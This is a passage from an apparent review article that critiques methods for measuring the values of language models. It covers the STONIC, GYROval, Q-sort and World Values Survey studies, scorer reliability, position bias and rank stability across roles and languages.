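| Choices and free answers | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| PVQ-40 and free answers | 14 | 0.037 | −0.18 to 0.46 |

The obvious reading is that a model's values stay similar between ratings and choices and change when it writes freely. But the 0.73 has an advantage that comes from how the profiles are built. Let *v*ᴀ and *v*ʙ be the lists of ten value scores that ValueLlama gives to two responses, and let *r*ᴀ and *r*ʙ be the model's ratings of them. The rating profile weights each response by its rating, after subtracting the average of the two ratings. For a situation with two responses, that gives

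½(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ)(*v*ᴀ − *v*ʙ).

If the model chooses A in both orders, the choice profile is *v*ᴀ − *v*ʙ. If it chooses B in both, the profile is *v*ʙ − *v*ᴀ. Whenever a model chooses the response it rated higher, its rating and choice profiles for that situation therefore have exactly the same shape, and they would even if the scorer had labelled the responses at random. The high correlation between ratings and choices is thus largely another measure of how often models choose the response they rated higher, and gives little independent evidence about values.

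Free answers don't have this advantage, because the scorer has to read a new text. Their profiles also measure something slightly different. Achievement cancels out of the rating and choice profiles when both written responses support it equally, but it counts in full in the free-answer profile when the model supports it in its own answer.

This may explain the largest difference between ratings and free answers in the average profiles. (The averages cover 14 configurations for the PVQ-40, 18 for ratings, 23 for choices and 34 for free answers.)

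| Value | Rank, PVQ-40 | Rank, ratings | Rank, choices | Rank, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

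Achievement ranks tenth in the ratings and fourth in the free answers, and it accounts for about half of the total squared difference between those two columns.

Universalism is low in the free answers because the scorer rarely detects it. It appeared in only 4.5% of the answers, but those answers supported it strongly, with an average of 0.96 on a scale from −1 to 1. Self-direction appeared in 28% of all answers, with average support of only 0.30. STONIC's averages include the answers in which a value does not appear, so a value's score depends on both how often it appears and how strongly the answers support it. The original GPV method averages only over relevant statements. A similar rule here would move universalism from ninth place to first and self-direction from fifth to ninth. The orderings under the two rules have a rank correlation of 0.44, so changing the averaging rule changes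 the average profile about as much as switching between ratings and free answers typically does.

### How much of the gap could come from the scorer

Chetvergov and colleagues checked the free-answer results with five scorers. The main one is GPV with ValueLlama. Another keeps the statements that GPV extracts but replaces ValueLlama with DeBERTa, a classifier that detects whether a value is present. Two more apply DeBERTa directly to the text, one sentence by sentence and the other all at once. The last, FULCRA, predicts a score for every Schwartz value from the complete answer.

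Three people also labelled 200 free answers, 50 from each collection. For each of the ten values, they recorded whether the answer supported it, opposed it, mentioned it without a clear direction or did not express it. A value counted as present if at least two of the three found it.

| Scorer | Answers with any score | Same top value as DeBERTa by sentence | Agreement with people (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
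| GPV with ValueLlama | 53.1% | 31.3% | 0.585 |
| GPV with DeBERTa | 96.3% | 58.8% | 0.784 |
| DeBERTa, by sentence | 97.1% | – | Not reported |
| DeBERTa, whole answer | 97.1% | 82.2% | Not reported |
| FULCRA | 97.1% | 32.1% | 0.893 (91 answers) |

AUROC is the probability that a scorer gives a higher score to a value that is present than to one that is absent, so guessing gives 0.5. The main scorer does only slightly better than guessing. Chetvergov and colleagues point out that ValueLlama was trained for relevance and direction, not for finding every value in a text. That is a fair defence, but a scorer that misses values will still produce inaccurate profiles.

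FULCRA's result looks much better, although it covers fewer than half of the labelled answers. But FULCRA detects several values in almost every answer, and the median gap between its top two is only 0.00024, so it may identify which values are present without being able to show which matters most. The human labels do not record priority either, so they cannot be used to check whether any of the scorers ranks the values correctly.

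The people often disagreed too. Fleiss' kappa was 0.415 for their presence labels and 0.403 for their labels across all four categories. Kappa is the share of possible agreement beyond chance that was achieved, (observed − chance)/(1 − chance). Observed agreement on presence was 73.8%, which implies that about 55% agreement was expected by chance. Part of the difficulty therefore lies in the task, since a short piece of advice can reasonably suggest several values.

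In another study by the same group, *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), two people each chose the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts and agreed on 62.4% of them. These texts should have been easier to label, because the study selected only texts to which ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini gave the same main value. Those two models had agreed on only 34% of the texts that both labelled (14,516 of 43,165). When 20 other models labelled the selected texts, they labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism.

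Universalism is also where the STONIC scorers differ most visibly. It ranks second from bottom in the free answers when ValueLlama scores them, but among the top three when DeBERTa scores the same statements. When the researchers read selected answers themselves, they found that ValueLlama often gave no score to explicit statements about environmental responsibility, which DeBERTa classified as universalism. Security is more robust, ranking in the top three with all five scorers.

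By a rough calculation, scoring errors could account for part or all of the gap between ratings and free answers. For a typical model, the ValueLlama and FULCRA profiles of the same free answers have a rank correlation of 0.71. If the rating profile and the free-answer profile each had a reliability of 0.71, a measured correlation of 0.43 between them would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.61 (0.43/0.71). The ValueLlama profile correlates at only 0.39 with the profile from GPV and DeBERTa. If the reliability were that low, scoring errors could account for the entire gap.

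Neither figure is a proper estimate of reliability. DeBERTa measures presence and ValueLlama measures support, so their scores would differ even if both were perfect. Scorers that make the same mistakes would also agree more than their accuracy justifies. The written responses are no easier to score, since the correlations between scorers on individual responses are only 0.11 to 0.14. The scorer could therefore explain much of the gap with free text, but STONIC does not show how much.

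Evidence from a simpler scoring task supports the same conclusion. Moore and colleagues found large models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and they only had to score whether an answer supported or opposed something, which is much easier than ranking ten values.

The correlation of 0.037 between the PVQ-40 and free answers needs the same caution. Didenko and colleagues describe it as "virtually no empirical alignment" and use it to justify measuring values with a single task. This is a reasonable description of the scores, since the correlation was positive in eight of the 14 configurations and never exceeded 0.46. But it does not show that models' self-descriptions are unrelated to the values in their advice, because the figure depends on the scorer that agreed least with people and on situations that do not match the questionnaire.

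### Too little coverage and no effect

STONIC supports no claim that any of the 35 configurations has the same value profile in two tasks. This does not show that the profiles differ. No model could have passed the comparisons with free answers, however consistent its values were, because the researchers required valid scores for at least 80% of the situations in every collection, and ValueLlama scored no more than 78% of any configuration's free answers overall.

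The estimates suggest a weak relation between a model's ratings and its free answers on the same situation. Chetvergov and colleagues compared each model's rating profile for a situation with its free-answer profile for the same situation, then with those for randomly chosen other situations. They subtracted the second similarity from the first to remove whatever a model favours in every situation. The difference was positive in all 18 configurations with enough data, with a median of 0.070, and the confidence interval excluded zero in 14 of them. Showing that there was no relation would have required good coverage and estimates close to zero.

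The five scorers agreed on the direction of the comparisons with free answers in 94–100% of cases. They also ranked the models almost identically on an exploratory index of consistency, with correlations of at least 0.966. These correlations are less informative than they look, because the index combines the value profiles with the agreement between ratings and choices, which is the same for every scorer.

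Missing answers also limit the finding that ratings predict choices to models trained to follow instructions. Of the 18 configurations without a usable comparison of ratings and choices, 14 are base models, most of which gave no valid ratings because they did not reply with exactly one of the six phrases. The only base model with a usable comparison, Granite 3.3 8B, gave valid ratings only 33% of the time and had the smallest effect (0.084) of the 17 configurations that could be compared.

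Several base versions of Qwen gave almost no valid ratings but answered nearly all the choice questions, so their failure to return one of the six rating phrases depends on the format and should not be read as indifference. Four instruction-trained configurations also lacked a usable comparison between ratings and choices. Ministral 3 14B, for example, gave valid ratings throughout but no valid choices. Researchers could partly avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the six phrases, although that would be a different instrument.

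Almost all the base models did produce free text, and their average profiles closely resemble those of the trained versions, with a median difference of at most 0.025 for any value. Further training may have little effect on the values in free text, or the scorer may mainly pick up the subject of the situation, which is the same for both versions. Because of the missing ratings, it is also unclear whether further training creates the link between ratings and choices or only teaches models to answer in a format that makes the link measurable.

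## Instruments built for language models

Some problems with the instruments described so far come from using materials made for another purpose. The PVQ's questions are about a life that models do not lead, and its portraits may have been in the models' training data. The borrowed situations in STONIC mix subjects, roles and values in whatever proportions their original authors chose. A researcher who writes an instrument for models can avoid these problems by writing new scenarios that require a decision and designing them so that the effect of each circumstance can be measured.

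Didenko and colleagues did this in GYROval, a benchmark released in September 2026. It measures two dimensions that political scientists use to compare countries in the World Values Survey. One runs from sacred to secular values, and the other from obedience to emancipation, which covers autonomy, choice, equality and having a voice. Each dimension has four facets. The researchers combined these eight facets with seven themes, such as family, work and science, and with four roles, in which the model advises a user, acts as an agent, chooses on somebody's behalf or judges what somebody else did. The benchmark has one scenario for each of the 8 × 7 × 4 = 224 combinations.

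Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and three experts screened them. Each scenario offers two defensible courses of action, and a model's score on a dimension is the share of its answers that fall on the secular or emancipative side. Twenty models took the test in English at temperature zero, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Russian models. Eleven of them also took the test in Russian translation and were run a second time at the temperature their developers recommend. Two of the Russian models gave identical results throughout, so the panel contains 19 distinct respondents.

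### Agreement between several rankings

The main question in GYROval is whether the models keep the same order when the circumstances change. With four roles there are four rankings of the models, and Kendall's W measures how well they all agree. For *m* rankings of *n* models without ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where *S* is the sum of squared differences between each model's total of ranks and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model ends up with the same total.

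Suppose three models rank 1, 2, 3 as advisers and 1, 3, 2 as agents. Their totals are 2, 5 and 5, the average is 4, and S = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. W is then 72/96 = 0.75. Random rankings give a W of 1/m on average, which is 0.5 with two rankings, so this W is only 0.25 above what chance would give. The average rank correlation between pairs of rankings, (mW − 1)/(m − 1), is easier to compare across cases. Here it is 0.5.

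| What changes | Rankings | Models | W, obedient–emancipative | W, sacred–secular | W expected by chance | Average rank correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.65 and 0.35 |
| Theme | 7 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.59 and 0.41 |
| Language | 2 | 11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 and 0.79 |
| Temperature | 2 | 11 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.97 and 0.99 |

Every W in the table is above the 95th percentile for random rankings, but the agreement across roles and themes is partial and comes mostly from models at the top and bottom of the rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first or second in all four roles on both dimensions. In the middle of the rankings, T-lite ranks 19th in one role and 4th in another on the obedient–emancipative dimension.

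Some of this movement is unavoidable, since each role has its own scenarios and a model's average over 28 of them is noisy. Didenko and colleagues estimated the highest agreement that perfectly stable models could reach by swapping matched scenarios between the roles and recalculating the rankings 800 times. The observed rank correlations across roles were 82% of that maximum on the obedient–emancipative dimension and 62% on the sacred–secular one. Changing the role therefore reorders the models more than the choice of scenarios would explain.

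### Stable order, moving scores

Averaged over all the models, the secular or emancipative share was 57% when the model acted as an agent and 80% when it judged somebody else's behaviour. It also varied by theme, from 55% for science to 76% for family.

A ranking of models stays the same if every score changes by the same amount, and it can stay the same even if the scores change by different amounts. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second option, usually the secular or emancipative one, in 79% of agent scenarios and 88% of judging scenarios. Sonar Pro's share rose more than three times as much, from 35% to 68%, but was still 20 points lower in the judging scenarios.

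A statement such as "this model is 70% emancipative" is therefore incomplete without the mix of roles and themes. Developers also should not rely on a model's score as an adviser to predict how it will behave as an agent. On the obedient–emancipative dimension, scores varied across roles by only 7 points for DeepSeek v3.2 but by 46 points for GigaChat 2 Max. Each scenario appears in only one role, so part of these differences may come from how Gemini wrote the scenarios for each role.

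Whether a W of about 0.7 means that model rankings are stable depends on the standard. Didenko and colleagues describe a study by Trhlik and colleagues (2026) that compared emotions and personality traits in the text of nine models across five deployment contexts. The average W was 0.66, and Trhlik and colleagues, who required full invariance, concluded that rankings do not hold across contexts. Didenko and colleagues found similar figures for role but concluded that rankings do hold, because they required only better-than-chance agreement. The models in GYROval also differ more from one another, so their ranking is less likely to change.

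The results for language are more clearly encouraging. In an earlier study by the same group, which asked single questions without a detailed scenario, changing the language often altered the answers more than changing the model did. In GYROval, switching to Russian moved scores by only about 3 points on average. The researchers attribute this stability to the detailed scenarios, but the two studies also used different theories of culture and different models.

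### What else could keep the order stable

Values are only one possible cause of a consistent ranking. GYROval always presented each item's two options in the same order. A word-based check identified the secular or emancipative option in 141 items, and that option came second in 129 of them. A model that tends to pick the second option will therefore look secular and emancipative.

Two models with identical values might both choose the emancipative option 60% of the time when they answer based on content. On 15% of the questions, however, one model picks the second option regardless of content, and the other picks the first. If the emancipative option always comes second, their scores are 66% and 51%. The same gap would appear in every role, theme and language, so the ranking would be stable even though the models' values are the same.

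In STONIC, the share of choices that went to the first option differed by up to 27 points between models, almost as much as the 29-point range of overall scores in GYROval (55% to 84%). Most of the models differ between the two, so this comparison shows only that position bias could be large enough to matter. A pilot study by Didenko and colleagues found no substantial effect of order, but they have no record of how many items or which models it used. They plan to repeat the test with both orders.

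Reversing the options would not solve everything, because the second options are also slightly longer (73 characters on average, against 68) and contain more hedging words. If models tend to choose cautious wording, they will choose it in either position.

Didenko and colleagues also looked for the values inside four open-weight models. They trained simple classifiers to predict a model's choice from its internal activations, and these beat always guessing the more common choice by 7 to 40 percentage points. Inserting the corresponding pattern into a model's activations reversed between 50% and 100% of its choices. The researchers take these results as strong support for the benchmark's validity. But if the emancipative option nearly always comes second, a pattern that represents "second option" could produce both results. Including items with the options in reverse order would help distinguish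 the two explanations.

There is no human baseline either, so the scores cannot show whether a model is more secular than people. All the models also answered through the same prompt template. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, everything in the table above is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity, because the role, theme and language vary while the method stays the same. Agreement with a questionnaire or free text would be evidence of validity, but Didenko and colleagues did not test for it.

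### Sorting statements against one another

A better comparison with people requires both to do the same task, preferably one that leaves less room for habits of using a rating scale. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, used a Q-sort, a method from the 1950s in which respondents arrange statements by priority. Their 140 statements cover the 19 narrower values in Schwartz's revised theory. Respondents had to fill nine columns with fixed numbers of statements:

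| Column | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

No respondent can put every statement in the top column, so a general tendency to agree has no effect. Every completed sort has the same average and spread, which makes centring unnecessary. The people moved statements on a screen, while the models ranked all 140 from highest to lowest priority and a program put the first eight in column +4, the next twelve in +3, and so on.

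Forced sorting also has drawbacks. A respondent who cares equally about forty statements must still rank some above others, as in the forced choices between values described earlier. The format also doesn't by itself stop a model from favouring statements near the top of the list it receives.

The 35 people in the human sample lived in 22 countries and had 17 native languages. Factor analysis of a Q-sort groups people who sort the statements alike, whereas ordinary factor analysis groups questions that people answer alike. Each factor in a Q-sort is a typical arrangement of the statements that some of the people share. Zheng and colleagues found three factors, which they called "Empathic Protection" (22 people), "Civic Decency" (8) and "Liberty & Accountability" (5).

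Leaving out one person at a time hardly changed the factors (average correlations of 0.997, 0.981 and 0.950), so no single person determined the result. A new sample could still produce different factors, particularly in place of the one based on five people. Samples of this size are normal for the method, which aims to find a few shared viewpoints, not to estimate how common they are.

Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families then sorted the statements ten times at each of two temperatures, for 240 sorts in total. Zheng and colleagues mapped the statements once for people and once for each model at each temperature, then measured the fit between the human map and each model map in two ways. First, they rotated the human map onto the model's and correlated the coordinates. Second, they calculated the distance between every pair of statements on each map and computed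 the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

How closely models fit the human map differed considerably between model families, and in some models it depended on temperature. A model could also score well overall but fit poorly in particular regions of Schwartz's circle. Converting the rankings into columns had little effect on the results, but rewording the prompt changed them noticeably.

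These fit scores are harder to interpret than the sorting itself because the human and model maps are built differently. The human map uses each statement's position in the three typical arrangements, so it reflects priorities. The model's map comes from a principal component analysis of its ten runs, which normally begins by subtracting each statement's average position. If Zheng and colleagues did this, a statement the model put first in all ten runs would land at the centre of the map, and so would one it always put last. The map would then show how the model's answers varied between runs but not what it consistently preferred.

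A model that gave the same ranking every time would have no map. For this case, the researchers provided a substitute, which correlates the model's average ranking with each of the three human arrangements and reports the best match. This simpler measure seems better for judging whether a model shares people's priorities, although choosing the best of three matches will somewhat overstate the agreement.

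### Survey questions in 625 situations

The largest of these studies takes its questions from a human survey but uses a method of asking and scoring them designed for models. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models, 23 of them commercial and 83 open. Before each question, they described a situation that varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. Each of these four factors had five levels, which made 625 situations and about 150,000 queries per model. The questions, answer scales and scoring rules stayed the same, and the model answered each question separately.

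The scoring uses the probability of every answer on the scale, not only the most likely one. For a question about how important friends are, "very important" counts as 1.00, "rather important" as 0.66, "not very important" as 0.33 and "not at all important" as 0. If a model gives these answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, its score is 0.50 + 0.198 + 0.066 ≈ 0.76. The score therefore reflects how the model's probability is spread across the answers, and there is no free text to score. The method then combines the scores for all the questions linked to a Schwartz value.

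The situations changed scores for power, stimulation and hedonism most, and hardly changed those for universalism and benevolence. Descriptions of social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and descriptions of hierarchy affected six. Reasoning step by step before answering slightly raised a model's scores for hedonism and achievement. It also made the model about 12% less responsive to the situations overall, though more responsive to those involving risk.

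Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have values, which they define as a stable preference structure that shows in a model's judgements across contexts. They base this mainly on the finding that each model's profiles from different situations form a compact cluster, away from the profiles of about 95,000 human respondents. Their measure of the distance between clusters adds a term for the difference in averages to a term for the difference in spread. The two most distant countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the nearest country. The difference in averages accounted for about 92% of the squared distance.

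A compact cluster is weaker evidence than it seems. Each point in a model's cluster is that model's average over many questions in one situation, while each point in a human cluster is a different person. The model cluster's spread therefore shows how far situations move a single model, whereas the human cluster's spread shows how much people differ. The model's cluster could well be smaller even if models were as varied as people. A steady response bias would also produce a compact cluster some distance from the human one, unless the positively and negatively scored questions for each value cancelled the bias.

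A more basic difficulty is that the questions may not measure the values assigned to them. Five language models decided by majority vote which values each question measures. All five linked the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, but in Schwartz's theory concern for the people one has frequent contact with belongs to benevolence, so even unanimous labels can be doubtful. The human results also cast doubt on the labels. By this scoring, the average respondent's three highest values are universalism, power and conformity, whereas power regularly ranks near the bottom in Schwartz's own questionnaires. One explanation is that many of the "power" questions measure something else. Applying the same labels to models and people keeps the comparison consistent, but it does not ensure that the scores measure Schwartz's values.

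The researchers also argue that models resist correction. Part of their evidence is a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted which emoji belonged to a tweet and often repeated the same wrong answer. That shows consistent error on a task with a correct answer, which is not obviously a value. Another of their results suggests much less resistance. For two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, they estimated the least demanding intervention that would shift each of the ten values by a meaningful amount, and in 12 of the 20 cases a prompt was enough. Despite these objections, the results still support the narrower finding that models' answers to a fixed set of questions respond to context in patterned ways that differ from value to value.

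### A value list taken from models' own text

All three studies begin with a list of values that researchers derived from people. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that measures designed for people may miss features that only models have, and call for methods that start from the models. Ye and colleagues had already tried this in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025), a separate paper from their review.

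The approach adapts an old idea from personality psychology, that people develop words for the differences between them that matter most. Psychologists arrived at the Big Five personality traits by collecting such words and finding which ones tend to describe the same people. Ye and colleagues used language models to collect value words from text, scored text written by many models for those values and applied factor analysis to the scores. In place of Schwartz's ten values, they found five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They report that these factors describe models' values better than Schwartz's list does and predict a model's safety more accurately.

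Some of the differences between the five factors and Schwartz's ten values seem plausible. Hedonism has no counterpart among the five factors, and a model has no obvious use for pleasure of its own. Rationality is not one of Schwartz's ten values, but models' answers often appeal to evidence and careful reasoning. If the five factors are closer to what varies between models, the instruments may agree poorly partly because they are designed to measure distinctions that do not exist in models.

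However, factor analysis finds only values on which respondents differ, so it misses any value that every model supports equally. If training made all models equally honest, honesty would not appear as a factor, even if it strongly shaped their advice. The factors also depend on the scorer, as GPV's results did, and on the models in the sample, so a list derived from 2025 models might not fit 2026 models.

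A list of this kind also makes comparison with people harder, since nobody has tested whether the five factors describe human values. Zheng and colleagues contrast their Q-sort with a similar attempt by Biedma and colleagues (2024), who built a list of values from words that models generated. Zheng's group chose to fix the statements in advance so that people and models could sort the same ones. Researchers need that comparison to learn whether a model's priorities resemble those of its users, but not to predict which of two models will give riskier advice.
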